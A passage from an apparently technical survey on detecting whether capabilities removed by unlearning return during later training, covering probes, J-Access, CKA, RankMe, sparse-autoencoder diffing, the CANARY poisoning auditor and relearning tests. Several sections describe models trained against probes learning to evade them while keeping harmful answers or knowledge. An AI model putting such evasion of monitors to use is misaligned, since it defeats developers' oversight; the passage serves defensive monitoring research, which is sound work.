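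Before the run begins, a developer can check whether a probe could detect the return of a removed capability by fitting the same probe on the original model and the starting checkpoint. If the two scores are close, the probe cannot be used for this purpose, however accurate it is.

### Frozen, updated and refitted probes

Later training changes how a model encodes every concept, including those nobody tried to remove. The developer can respond with one of three kinds of probe. A frozen probe keeps the weights $w$ and $b$ from its first fit. An updated probe continues training from its previous weights on each new checkpoint's activations. A retrained, or refitted, probe starts from scratch on those activations. For logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, the updated and retrained probes differ only if the developer stops the update early, because the fit has a single best solution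 regardless of the starting weights.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) shows that a frozen probe can miss harmful behaviour after a model is trained against it. The experimenters fitted probes to recognise harmful answers from a model's activations, then penalised the model for high probe scores during training. With frozen probes, the model's activations moved across the probes' fixed boundaries and the penalty fell to zero, but the model kept giving harmful answers. When the experimenters updated the probes after every training step, harmful answers became much rarer.

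This is a harsher test than ordinary fine-tuning, which does not optimize against the monitor's probe. But a frozen probe can also go out of date during ordinary fine-tuning. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks*, taught Llama-3.2-1B to name relations in sentences, such as the city where a person died, in a series of tasks. They protected the earlier tasks by restricting how the weights could change. In one run they turned this protection off at the fifth task, and the model stopped naming any of the earlier relations correctly. The table gives accuracy on the first three tasks.

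| Model | Its own answers | Refitted probe | Probe from the protected run, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection on | 81.6% | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| Protection off | 0.0% | 81.4% | 10.6% |
| Before any of the tasks | not tested | 78.3% | not tested |

With only the unchanged probe, the knowledge would have seemed nearly gone, but the refitted probe still separated the old relations well. Kim and Choi conclude that the model mainly lost access to information that remained in its activations.

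Most of the 81.4% in the last row could reflect the probe's own training and the model's general grasp of English, because a probe scored 78.3% on a model that had not yet been trained on any of these tasks. On the fourth task, the refitted probe did slightly worse on the unprotected model (70.7%) than on the untrained one (71.8%). Another of Kim and Choi's tests also gives reason for caution. They fitted a small correction to the unprotected model's final activations so that its own output stage could use them again. The correction raised accuracy to 92% on the relations used to fit it but left it at 0% on other old relations, whereas a general reconnection would have raised accuracy on both.

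A refitted probe's score can also stay the same while behaviour changes a great deal. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, one model's score on a test of honesty rose from 0.47 to 0.70 during training. Newly fitted probes distinguished honest from dishonest answers with an AUROC of 0.99 both before and after training. The experimenters consider this a good result because auditors can still find the concept, but a developer relying on the probes to detect a change would have missed this one.

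A model may not use the information that a probe finds. Rupa and Andy tested this by removing the probe's direction from Pythia-70M's activations at one layer. The memorisation gap at that layer fell from 64 points to 16, but the model recited the memorised text almost as well as before.

It would therefore help to run a frozen probe and a refitted one side by side. The frozen probe should come from the original model, so that its score measures how far the activations have moved back toward their old encoding. Kodama and colleagues' small networks tended to return to their old encoding, which is some reason to expect this score to rise. If the refitted probe's score stays high, a rise in the frozen probe's score may mean that suppression is weakening, while a fall probably means only that the encoding has drifted. A second frozen probe, for a subject that was not removed, would show how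 much drift to expect.

### J-Access: reading names through the model's own output stage

A readout that is never trained on the answers avoids some of these problems. Song and colleagues built one called J-Access and tested it on TOFU's fictional authors. J-Access gives the model a question that refers to a forgotten author without naming them, then checks whether pieces of the name are easy to read from the middle and later layers, even though the model does not say the name.

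The logit lens does something similar, but it assumes that middle and final layers encode information in the same way, which may be false, especially after unlearning. J-Access uses a newer tool, the Jacobian lens, which first estimates what the remaining layers would do to the activations. It computes

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{T,p'}}{\partial h_{\ell,p}}\right],\qquad p'\ge p,$$

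where $h_{\ell,p}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token position $p$, and $T$ is a later target layer. Each entry of the matrix $J_\ell$ says how much one number at layer $T$ changes, on average, when one number at layer $\ell$ increases slightly. The average covers ordinary text and includes only effects on the same or later positions, since a token cannot influence earlier ones. The lens then converts the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

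$$z_{\ell,p}=W_U\,\text{Norm}(J_\ell\,h_{\ell,p}),$$

where $\text{Norm}$ and $W_U$ are the model's own final rescaling and output matrix. Because the lens learns from ordinary text, it cannot pick up the forgotten facts from labelled examples as a fitted probe can.

For question $i$, the access indicator $a_i$ is 1 if any piece of the author's name is among the ten highest-scoring tokens at any of the chosen layers and positions, and 0 otherwise. The measure leaves out questions on which the model says any part of the name, since a behavioural test already catches those. The access rate of a model $\phi$ on the remaining questions $I$ is

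$$A(\phi;I)=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}a_i(\phi).$$

J-Access places this rate on a scale where the clean reference's rate is 0 and the original model's rate is 1. All three models' rates are calculated on the questions where the unlearned model stayed silent. In a hypothetical example, if a name surfaced on 10% of those questions in the clean reference, 60% in the original model and 45% in the unlearned model, J-Access would be (45 − 10)/(60 − 10), or 0.7.

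They applied the measure to 398 publicly released models, covering eight unlearning methods with many settings. The access rate was higher than the clean reference's in 85% of the models, and the difference was significant in 73% after correcting for the number of tests. The median J-Access was 0.69, so a typical model had moved less than a third of the way from the original to the clean reference. The median was 1.00 for a method that trains the model to reply that it does not know, and 0.00 for NPO. For RMU it was 0.88, which suggests that an RMU model's activations can still hold removed knowledge when ordinary probes score low. The comparison is loose, because these facts came from fine-tuning and some of the RMU settings were weak.

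Several checks support the measure. The signal disappeared for similar invented people the models had never seen, and it was stronger for the right names than for matched decoys. Refitting the lens on the unlearned models made little difference.

### What J-Access predicts

Song and colleagues then tested whether J-Access could predict recovery. They fine-tuned selected unlearned models on questions about some forgotten authors and measured how much knowledge about others returned. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare rankings and run from −1 to +1.

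| Comparison with J-Access before fine-tuning | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Steps needed to recover | −0.70 |
| Extent of recovery | +0.35 |
| Extent, adjusted for behavioural forgetting and general ability | +0.33 |
| Extent, among models from the same method | +0.45 |
| Extent, same method, counting words from the answers as well as names | +0.71 |
| Extent, only models that passed the behavioural test | +0.18 |

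Models with high J-Access scores clearly tended to recover faster. The correlation of −0.70 is not adjusted for how well each model had forgotten, so part of it may come from badly unlearned models that had less to relearn. The scores were less closely related to how much each model recovered. A correlation of +0.35 accounts for about an eighth of the variation in the rankings, and +0.18 for about 3%. The last figure matters most to a developer, who is unlikely to start monitoring from a model that had failed the behavioural test.

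J-Access did not predict which individual facts would return. The version that Song and colleagues had fixed in advance had an AUROC of 0.504, which is no better than guessing. The probability of the right answer was slightly better, at 0.582, and adding J-Access to the other predictors improved them by only 0.0002. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning disables a route shared by all the facts. Fine-tuning on a few facts would reopen the route for the rest, and which ones returned first would depend mostly on the fine-tuning.

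Song and colleagues based their forecast on J-Access measured at a single checkpoint, before fine-tuning. They did not track it during the run, so they did not test whether it can signal that a removed capability is returning. The forecast could help a developer choose between candidate starting checkpoints, or decide how closely to monitor the one already chosen.

If a developer used the published formula as a running alarm, the score could fall while the capability was returning. Suppose that at the starting checkpoint the model does not say the name on 100 questions, and that the name is accessible on 60 of them, a rate of 60%. Later training then makes the model say 30 of those 60 names. The formula no longer counts those 30 questions, which leaves 30 accessible names among 70 questions, a rate of 43%. The developer could avoid this by keeping the list of questions from the starting checkpoint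 and counting every name the model says as accessible.

### Training against the probe

A developer with a good probe may want to use it during removal, training the model until the probe finds nothing. Song and colleagues tried this by adding a penalty on the Jacobian lens signal to an unlearning method. They compared the results with models from other methods, using a second internal measure called the Unlearning Depth Score. The score is based on activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a network into another and see how the output changes. It therefore measures whether activations can affect the answer, not just whether they contain information, which is all a probe tests. A higher score means deeper deletion, and across the unlearned models the score had a correlation of −0.72 with J-Access.

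| Model | J-Access | Depth score | Share of facts revived by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.283 |
| Penalty weight 5 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.347 |
| Penalty weight 10 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.387 |
| Gradient difference, deep deletion | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.025 |
| Gradient difference, shallow deletion | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.800 |
| RMU, deep deletion | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.000 |
| RMU, shallow deletion | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.695 |
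| IdkDPO | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.020 |

The penalty lowered J-Access from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that later fine-tuning revived rose from 0.283 to 0.387. The depth score hardly changed. The model had learned to keep the names out of the activations that the lens reads, but it still retained the knowledge.

Neither J-Access nor the depth score is enough by itself, even without a penalty. The unpenalised model and the shallow gradient-difference model have similar J-Access scores, but the shallow model revived almost three times as many facts, and only the depth score distinguishes them. IdkDPO, a method that trains the model to prefer "I don't know" answers, has nearly the same depth score as the model with a penalty weight of 5. J-Access does distinguish these two models, which revived 2% and 35% of the facts respectively.

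Refitting the probe during training does not fully solve the problem. Rupa and Andy trained Pythia-70M against a probe on the last token and refitted it every 25 steps. A new probe that averaged the activations over all tokens still scored 91% to 96% in the middle layers. They then trained against the averaged activations as well, which lowered a linear probe's score at one middle layer to 55%, but the best of eight types of classifier still scored 79% there. A developer who uses a probe during removal therefore needs a monitoring probe that differs from it in more than its fitted weights.

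## Comparing the representations of two checkpoints

Some measures directly compare the activations of two models on the same inputs, so they do not need the labelled examples or fitting that a probe requires. If a later checkpoint's activations on the forget set become more similar to the original model's, the removed capability may be returning. These measures cannot identify which knowledge has returned, and most also respond to changes unrelated to the target capability.

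### Linear centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), in its usual linear form, scores from 0 to 1 how similarly two models arrange the same set of inputs. The developer runs the inputs through both models and records the activations at one layer in two tables, $X$ and $Y$, with a row for each input and a column for each number in the layer's activations. After subtracting every column's average, the developer computes

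$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score stays the same if two neurons swap roles or if all the activations double. As *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recounts, CKA could match corresponding layers of networks trained from different random starting weights, which several earlier measures had failed to do.

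Suppose a layer has two neurons and four inputs. In the original model, the first neuron separates viruses from bacteria and the second separates questions from statements. Removing the capability silences the first neuron, and later training restores it to half its original strength.

| Input | Original model | Starting checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a virus | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 1 |
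| Statement about a virus | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | 0.5, −1 |
| Question about a bacterium | −1, 1 | 0, 1 | −0.5, 1 |
| Statement about a bacterium | −1, −1 | 0, −1 | −0.5, −1 |

Every column already averages zero. With the original model as $X$ and the starting checkpoint as $Y$, the three products are

$$X^{\top}X=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y^{\top}Y=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y^{\top}X=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},$$

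so CKA is $16/(\sqrt{32}\times 4)$, or 0.71. The same calculation for the later checkpoint gives 0.86 with the original model and 0.97 with the starting checkpoint. As the removed distinction came back, similarity to the original rose from 0.71 to 0.86, and similarity to the starting checkpoint fell from 1 to 0.97.

### Choosing the comparisons

The developer can compute both similarities on forget-set inputs at every checkpoint. If similarity to the original model rises while similarity to the starting checkpoint falls, that suggests the model is moving back toward the old encoding. If both fall, the model is moving toward a new encoding, as models generally do in training. *POUR* (2025) uses a similar design to judge unlearning methods, comparing the unlearned model with the original and with a retrained clean reference, on the forget set and the retain set separately.

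The retain set shows how much change to expect from ordinary training. A careful removal hardly alters the activations on retain-set inputs, so their similarity to the original model's activations starts near 1 and later training can only lower it. Similarity on the forget set would probably drift down too if the capability were not returning. If forget-set similarity stays flat while retain-set similarity falls, a partial return may be cancelling out the drift.

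This control works only if the new data affect both sets of inputs about equally. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on reading comprehension and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. In both cases, a measure related to CKA showed that activations changed much more on inputs like the training data than on ordinary Wikipedia sentences. If the retain set consists of instructions and the forget set of scientific papers, instruction tuning will therefore change activations more on the retain set than on the forget set. The developer should match the two sets in format and length.

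Merchant and colleagues found most of the change in the top layers. Layer choice matters for unlearned models too. In one of Yong and colleagues' image classifiers, the original network, which had forgotten nothing, scored about 0.9 for similarity to the clean reference at each of the first three layers measured. A developer who compared only those layers would have seen little difference between a model with the knowledge and one without it.

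The clean reference is less useful for CKA comparisons than for test scores, because two networks trained separately on the same data can encode it differently. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) reports that separately retrained copies of one image network differed so much that an unlearned model was about as similar to the chosen reference as another retrained copy was. *AI Engram* (2026) therefore treats the similarity between retrained copies as the highest score an unlearned model can be expected to reach. In *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026), models that had unlearned successfully were not necessarily closer to the clean reference than the original model was. Comparisons among the original model and the checkpoints avoid much of this problem because they all descend from the same weights.

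### Ways that CKA can mislead

CKA gives most weight to whatever varies most. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* makes this visible by rewriting the formula as

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i^X\lambda_j^Y\,(u_i^X\cdot u_j^Y)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_i^X)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_j^Y)^2}},$$

where each $u$ is a pattern of activation across the inputs and $\lambda$ is its strength. If the question-or-statement neuron in the example were ten times as strong in every model, silencing the virus neuron would lower CKA only from 1 to 0.99995. The removed distinction could vanish and return without any visible change in the score. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) adds that duplicated and redundant features also distort the score, so two models can carry the same information and still score low.

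A few outlying inputs can dominate the CKA score in the same way. With one neuron per model, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation. Suppose two neurons respond to 100 inputs in unrelated ways, with values of about 1 in size, and both give 30 on one further input. CKA is then about 0.81, even though the neurons' responses are unrelated on all but one input. A developer can check for this by leaving out the inputs with the largest activations and recomputing the score.

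Unrelated activations can also look alike when there are few inputs compared with the number of activation values per input. With 100 inputs and 4,096 values each, two tables of random numbers would score about 0.98. A "debiased" version of the formula corrects for this. Noise can lower the score. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding enough irrelevant noise to one of two otherwise identical representations reduces CKA to around $\sqrt{k/P}$ or less, where $k$ is the number of dimensions the representation uses and $P$ is the number of inputs. For 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, that is 0.1.

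CKA is also symmetric, so swapping the two models gives the same score. In the example, the score would be 0.71 whether the second model had lost the virus neuron or gained it. Comparing each checkpoint with both the original and the starting checkpoint only partly solves this, because a model could regain one feature and lose another.

Even an accurate similarity score may miss a large change in behaviour. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) describes LLaVA, a model that takes images as well as text, after unlearning on harmful text. The success rate of harmful requests made through images fell from 86% to 1%, but debiased CKA between the model's representations of harmful images before and after unlearning was still 0.95. The paper concludes that unlearning had moved the boundary between answering and refusing, and had barely changed how the model represented the images. Later training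 could presumably move that boundary back with as little effect on CKA. In the other five combinations of model and experiment, lower CKA did go with a larger change in behaviour.

### Separating reversible from irreversible forgetting

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) makes the most extensive use of these measures on unlearned language models. It examines whether a model's activations show if its forgetting can be reversed. The paper calls forgetting reversible if brief retraining restores the lost performance, and catastrophic if performance on the retain set collapses too.

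In their main experiments, they trained Yi-6B to forget scientific abstracts and computer code, and Qwen2.5-7B to forget mathematics problems. They used six methods: gradient ascent alone and with two kinds of protection for the retain set, NPO with and without such protection, and training on random labels. Each model received either one removal request or a series of up to 100, at various learning rates. They then briefly fine-tuned the model, usually on the forget set. Smaller tests added RMU, three other methods and five more models.

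Besides CKA, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most. PCA similarity is the cosine of the angle between a layer's main direction in the original model and in the later one. PCA shift is how far the average activation has moved along the original model's top two directions. Averaging the shift over all $L$ layers gives the mean PCA distance,

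$$D=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sqrt{\Delta_{i,1}^2+\Delta_{i,2}^2},$$

where $\Delta_{i,1}$ and $\Delta_{i,2}$ are the movements along the two directions at layer $i$. They also estimated the Fisher information of each weight $w_j$,

$$F_j=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y\mid x)}{\partial w_j}\right)^2\right],$$

which is large when a small change in the weight would alter the model's predictions a lot.

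The table shows Yi-6B after 100 removal requests by gradient ascent. The original model's accuracy on the forget set was 78.9%.

| Learning rate | Forget-set accuracy, unlearned → relearned | Mean PCA distance, unlearned → relearned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% → 80.8% | 9.6 → 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% → 80.0% | 11.5 → 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | about 0% → 2.1% | 133.2 → 104.6 |

Accuracy after unlearning was a poor predictor of which models would recover, since 9.1% and 0% both look like near-total forgetting. The PCA distance, however, was more than ten times as large in the model that did not recover. The other measures showed the same pattern. At the highest learning rate, CKA with the original model fell close to zero in most layers and stayed there, and the Fisher values in middle and deep layers dropped by several orders of magnitude.

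But this contrast is between a badly damaged model and a ruined one. In all three rows, accuracy on the retain set had also collapsed, to 14% or less, and no developer would start monitoring from such a model. In the single-request experiments, which are closer to practice, gradient ascent lowered Yi-6B's forget-set accuracy to between 58% and 65%, depending on the learning rate. CKA stayed near 1 in both the unlearned and relearned models, so it had little room to rise, like a probe that already scores near its maximum.

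Another experiment, by Xu and colleagues, comes closer to following a return step by step. They fine-tuned a Yi-6B model that gradient ascent had reduced to 0% accuracy, using increasing amounts of unrelated text, measured as a share of the forget set's size. The last two columns give each change as a share of the change needed to return fully to the original model.

| Unrelated text | Forget-set accuracy | Mean PCA distance | Accuracy regained | Distance closed |
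|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 31.7 | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0.0% | 31.0 | 0% | 2% |
| 30% | 6.5% | 27.7 | 8% | 12% |
| 60% | 38.8% | 17.5 | 49% | 45% |
| 100% | 65.7% | 9.1 | 83% | 71% |

The distance tracked the recovery closely but gave at most a slight early warning, because accuracy had also begun to rise by the time the change in distance was noticeable. This model had also lost its general abilities, so the distance may mostly reflect the return of those abilities.

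A developer could not use these results to set an alarm threshold. The distance is in the units of the activations, which differ between models, and even within one model it does not reliably rank removal methods. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a gradient-ascent model at a distance of 2.56 recovered to 77.2%, while an NPO model at 1.26 reached 43.6%. Xu and colleagues claim that the measures predict recovery only when the amount and source of the retraining data are fixed, and they recommend combining them with behavioural tests and relearning.

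They also found one case of seemingly irreversible forgetting that left most of the model intact. WAGLE, a method that updates only the weights with the most influence on the forget set, cut Yi-6B's forget-set accuracy to 27.8%, and unrelated training raised it only to 31.5%. The PCA distance was 26.0 on the forget set and 8.4 on the retain set. Such a gap is encouraging in a starting checkpoint, but retain-set accuracy had still dropped by 14 points, and they did not retrain this model on the forget set.

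### RankMe and the learning of new capabilities

CKA needs a second model for comparison. RankMe describes a single model by estimating how many dimensions its activations effectively use. It takes the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the activation table, which measure the strength of each separate direction, and computes

$$\text{RankMe}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\bar\sigma_i\ln\bar\sigma_i\Big),\qquad \bar\sigma_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}.$$

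RankMe is 10 for ten equally strong directions and 1.4 for two directions with 90% and 10% of the strength. In the virus example, it is 2 for the original model, 1 for the starting checkpoint and 1.89 for the later one.

In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) tested whether RankMe changes before a model learns a new skill. He trained six transformers, with 405,000 to 151 million weights, on eight tasks such as copying, sorting and multiplication, each at three levels of difficulty. At each checkpoint he measured RankMe on 200 examples of a task. He counted the task as learned once accuracy stayed at 50% or more for three checkpoints in a row.

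RankMe fell sharply within the first 1,000 steps for every task in every model, then recovered. Models learned the easy tasks during the fall or soon after it. They learned the hard tasks (addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication) later, in one case after 56,000 steps. Across three random seeds, the fall preceded learning in all 54 combinations of hard task, model size and seed, although one of the paper's tables gives a rate of 89% for two of the sizes.

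Billa found the same pattern in Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints. On a logical deduction task that was hard for the model with 2.8 billion weights, RankMe fell to 7.8 by step 32 and recovered by step 1,000. Accuracy was still 0% at step 10,000, then reached 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000. Billa estimates that RankMe recovered about 49,000 steps before accuracy rose. Seven easier benchmarks showed no such lead.

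That lead is of limited use because RankMe falls at the start of training whatever the task, so the fall will precede anything the model learns late. RankMe also fell in the Pythia model with 410 million weights, reaching a similar low of 6.8 on logical deduction, but that model's accuracy peaked at 28% and then dropped to 4%. A developer who saw the fall in both models could not have told which would learn the task, or when. RankMe also did not predict the order in which models learned the hard tasks.

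A returning capability probably resembles the easy tasks, because the model does not have to build the skill from nothing and can relearn it in as little as a few dozen steps. Fine-tuning starts from a trained network, so there is no reason to expect the initial collapse that Billa measured. A filtered model that has to learn the subject from new data is more like the hard case, but Billa studied only training from scratch, so his results do not establish that RankMe would give a warning in that case.

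RankMe might be more useful for monitoring a model unlearned with RMU. RMU pushes activations on forget-set inputs toward a single direction, which should make RankMe on those inputs low at the affected layer. If later training weakened this disruption, the activations would spread out again and RankMe should rise. A developer could compare the original model with the starting checkpoint in advance to check whether RMU lowered RankMe.

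### Finding the features that changed

CKA and RankMe reduce thousands of changes to one number, but sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can break a change into parts that a person may be able to interpret. Comparing two models in this way is called model diffing. Models mix many concepts into the same neurons, which makes single neurons hard to interpret. An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few "features" chosen from a dictionary of many thousands. One feature might respond to DNA sequencing and another to legal citations.

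A crosscoder is an SAE that learns one dictionary for two models. As *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) explains, it gives each feature a separate direction in each model, which it uses to rebuild that model's activations. If a feature's direction is long in one model and almost zero in the other, the feature belongs mainly to the first. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares crosscoders with an SAE trained only on the difference between the models' activations,

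$$\Delta a=a_{\text{later}}-a_{\text{earlier}},\qquad f=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\Delta a+b_{\text{enc}}),$$

where $f$ lists the strength of each feature and ReLU sets negative values to zero. This dictionary covers only what changed, so it need not spend features on everything that stayed the same.

For monitoring, the earlier model would be the starting checkpoint, and a developer would look for features about the target subject that grew stronger. This only works if the SAE's dictionary contains those features. An SAE trained only on the starting checkpoint may lack them if the removal was thorough. Training the SAE on the original model would make it more likely to have them.

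### The CANARY auditor

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) uses this idea to audit fine-tuned models for signs that someone has mixed harmful examples into the fine-tuning data. The auditor needs the base model, the fine-tuned model and 10 to 30 unlabelled prompts from the relevant domain. It is unrelated to planted canaries, despite its name.

CANARY runs each prompt once through each model and subtracts the base model's activation at the last token of a middle layer from the fine-tuned model's, giving $\Delta h$. An SAE trained on the base model converts this difference into features. CANARY discards the features that Parekh associates with style and formatting, converts the rest back into activations, and takes the squared length:

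$$S(x)=\big\|\text{Dec}\big(\text{mask}(\text{Enc}(\Delta h(x)))\big)\big\|^2.$$

If the average over the prompts is far above the average for a clean fine-tuned model, the auditor raises an alarm.

In the main experiment, Parekh fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on medical advice that was 1% to 20% harmful. CANARY separated contaminated from clean models with an AUROC of 1.000 at every level. Tests of the models' written answers found nothing when less than 7.5% of the data was harmful, even with a method that exaggerates the effects of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.5. In a run with 5% harmful data, CANARY's score crossed the alarm level at the first saved checkpoint, while a clean run stayed below it throughout.

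According to the paper's abstract, the result at 1% holds for four model architectures, but the paper tested only the smallest model at that level. At 5%, AUROC was at least 0.95 for three of the four models, but about 0.82 for SmolLM2-1.7B because its clean fine-tunes varied much more. Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) lowered the smallest model's AUROC to between 0.82 and 0.86, with 2% to 15% harmful data. Many developers use LoRA, so this weakness matters outside deliberate attacks. The largest model had about 2 billion weights, and all the harmful data was medical advice.

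It is unclear how much the SAE contributes. In a separate test of recognising harmful prompts one at a time, CANARY scored 0.96, better than the length of the activation difference without the SAE filter (0.88) but no better than measuring how much the two models' next-token probabilities differed (also 0.96). Parekh argues for keeping the SAE because it identifies the features involved. Switching off a small group of them cut harmful answers from 70% to 10%.

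The score also seems to be a poor measure of how much harmful data a model was trained on. The gap between clean and contaminated models was 3.3 standard deviations at 1% harmful data and 3.7 at 20%, so twenty times as much harmful data barely widened it. A developer tracking the return of a removed capability needs a score that rises as the capability does.

A larger obstacle is that CANARY detects contamination, but a capability may return without any. Parekh could make a clean comparison model by leaving out the harmful examples. When an ordinary run on unrelated data brings a capability back, there are no harmful examples to leave out. The developer could instead compare the scores for target prompts with those for matched harmless prompts, or apply the same fine-tuning to a clean reference model. Even then, the score is a squared length and has no sign, so the developer would also need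 a signed measure, like the one for weights, to recognise a move back toward the original model.

### MNEME: predicting side effects

In *Reviving Your Mneme*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) used a crosscoder to predict what else a model loses when a developer removes something. Their tool, MNEME, compares the models before and after the change on 200 million tokens of general text, so it does not need the unlearning or fine-tuning data. Another language model describes each feature that grew stronger or weaker, and the tool groups the descriptions by subject.

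Kassem and colleagues tested MNEME on three models treated with RMU to lower their WMDP scores. They compared the subjects MNEME named with the MMLU subjects in which each model had become worse. MNEME identified 96% of the damaged subjects for the smallest model and 92% for Llama-3-8B. For Zephyr-7B, the paper reports 98% in the text and 88% in the chart. Random selection found 47%. The paper calls this measure accuracy, but it ignores false alarms, so a tool that named every subject would score 100%.

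Other results were more mixed. MNEME found 68% of the harmful behaviours in a model that gave harmful answers to unrelated questions after being fine-tuned on insecure code. It found 93% in a model whose safety training had weakened after ordinary instruction tuning, but GPT-4o found 94% by guessing from a description of the task.

MNEME predicts the damage from a single change and does not track whether a removed capability returns. A developer could use the same method to compare the starting checkpoint with a later one, then search the descriptions for the target subject. This might reveal a return in a neighbouring area that no test question covered. It could also miss the return of a narrow capability, because general text contains few examples of a specialised subject and the crosscoder may never learn a feature for it. Kassem and colleagues say their method is weak on rare capabilities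 and narrow fine-tuning. MNEME is also better suited to an occasional audit than to every checkpoint, because each new pair of checkpoints would need its own crosscoder, whereas CANARY can reuse one SAE.

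## Relearning tests on a copy of the checkpoint

A relearning test measures how much further training a checkpoint needs before the removed capability comes back. The developer copies the checkpoint, fine-tunes the copy briefly on some of the removed facts, and counts the steps it takes to reach a fixed score on the others. The developer then discards the copy, and the main run continues as before. If a later checkpoint needs fewer steps than the starting checkpoint did, training has made the capability easier to recover, even if both checkpoints score no better than guessing on ordinary tests.

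### Independent facts and identical training

The training facts should not help a model work out the held-out facts, so that any gain on the held-out facts comes from knowledge already in the weights. For example, if all the lighthouses on one coast are the same colour, a model that had never known their colours could learn the rule from some of them and get the rest right. Deeb and Roger therefore require that training on one group of facts should not raise accuracy on the other in a model that never learned either. Dates and other arbitrary details can meet this condition, but skills mostly cannot. Deeb and Roger give coding as an example of a capability that is hard to split into independent parts.

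Even when the facts are independent, fine-tuning can raise the score a little. Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen their invented people and trained it on the birth years of some of them. Its best score on the others was 31.2%, about six points above guessing. The clean reference shows how large this gain is if it is trained exactly as the checkpoint is, on the same examples in the same order, with the same learning rate and number of steps.

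Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with small image classifiers in *From Dormant to Deleted*. They had the classifiers unlearn a set of unusual aeroplane pictures, then fine-tuned them only on pictures from the retain set. With many unlearning methods, accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose from around 50% to nearly 100%. The clean reference stayed at 50% after the same fine-tuning, so the recovery must have come from what unlearning had left behind. With typical pictures, the unlearned classifiers behaved much like the clean reference, presumably because a network trained on other aeroplanes recognises typical ones anyway. A relearning test should therefore use facts that the clean reference cannot infer from its training data.

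### A worked example

Suppose a developer teaches a model randomly chosen construction years for 500 invented lighthouses, then removes that knowledge. In the relearning test, the developer trains a copy of the model on 400 of the lighthouses and tests it on the other 100, with four options per question. The table gives invented accuracies on those 100 questions.

| Relearning steps | Starting checkpoint | Later checkpoint | Clean reference | Original model |
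|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 27% | 25% | 92% |
| 4 | 30% | 41% | 26% | 92% |
| 8 | 37% | 62% | 28% | 93% |
| 16 | 55% | 75% | 30% | 92% |
| 32 | 74% | 80% | 30% | 92% |

To subtract fresh learning, the developer converts each accuracy to a recovered share, on which the clean reference is 0 and the original model is 1, using all three models' scores after the same number of steps. The later checkpoint's recovered share at step 8 is (62 − 28)/(93 − 28), or 0.52. If the developer sets the fixed level at one half and interpolates linearly between measurements, the starting checkpoint reaches it after about 21 steps and the later checkpoint after about 8. Their scores on the ordinary test, in the first row, differ by only one point. If the clean reference had also reached 62% by step 8, the later checkpoint's recovered share would have been zero.

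Song and colleagues use a similar rule. They record the first step at which the average probability of the right answer on the held-out questions reaches half the original model's level. Some models do not reach that level within the 32 steps allowed. A developer should record these as "more than 32 steps", because entering 32 would make a resistant model appear to have recovered at the last step.

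### Recovering facts that the retraining left out

Deeb and Roger established this kind of test for language models in 2024. They mainly used Llama 3 8B and four collections of facts. The first listed major twentieth-century events and their years. The second came from MMLU, whose subjects they grouped into ten categories that shared little information. The third was their reduced version of WMDP, and the fourth was a list of invented people with random birth years, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning. In each test, they retrained the model on 628 questions and scored it on another 157.

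They tested gradient difference, RMU, and a method that trains the model on random wrong answers. The removal used plain text, while the retraining and scoring used multiple-choice questions, because a real removal should cover the facts in any format. For the main results, they considered only models that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on material they were meant to keep. They then calculated

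$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{unlearned model's accuracy after retraining}}{\text{original model's accuracy after retraining}}.$$

The recovery rate on the knowledge from pretraining was at least 88% for all three methods. The rate on the invented birth years was below 35% for gradient difference and training on wrong answers, but still high for RMU.

The recovery rate counts correct guesses, so it somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%, which is 79% of the original's margin over chance. A model that had recovered nothing and guessed at random would still have a recovery rate of 42%. Correcting for guessing does not change the conclusion that most of the knowledge was still there.

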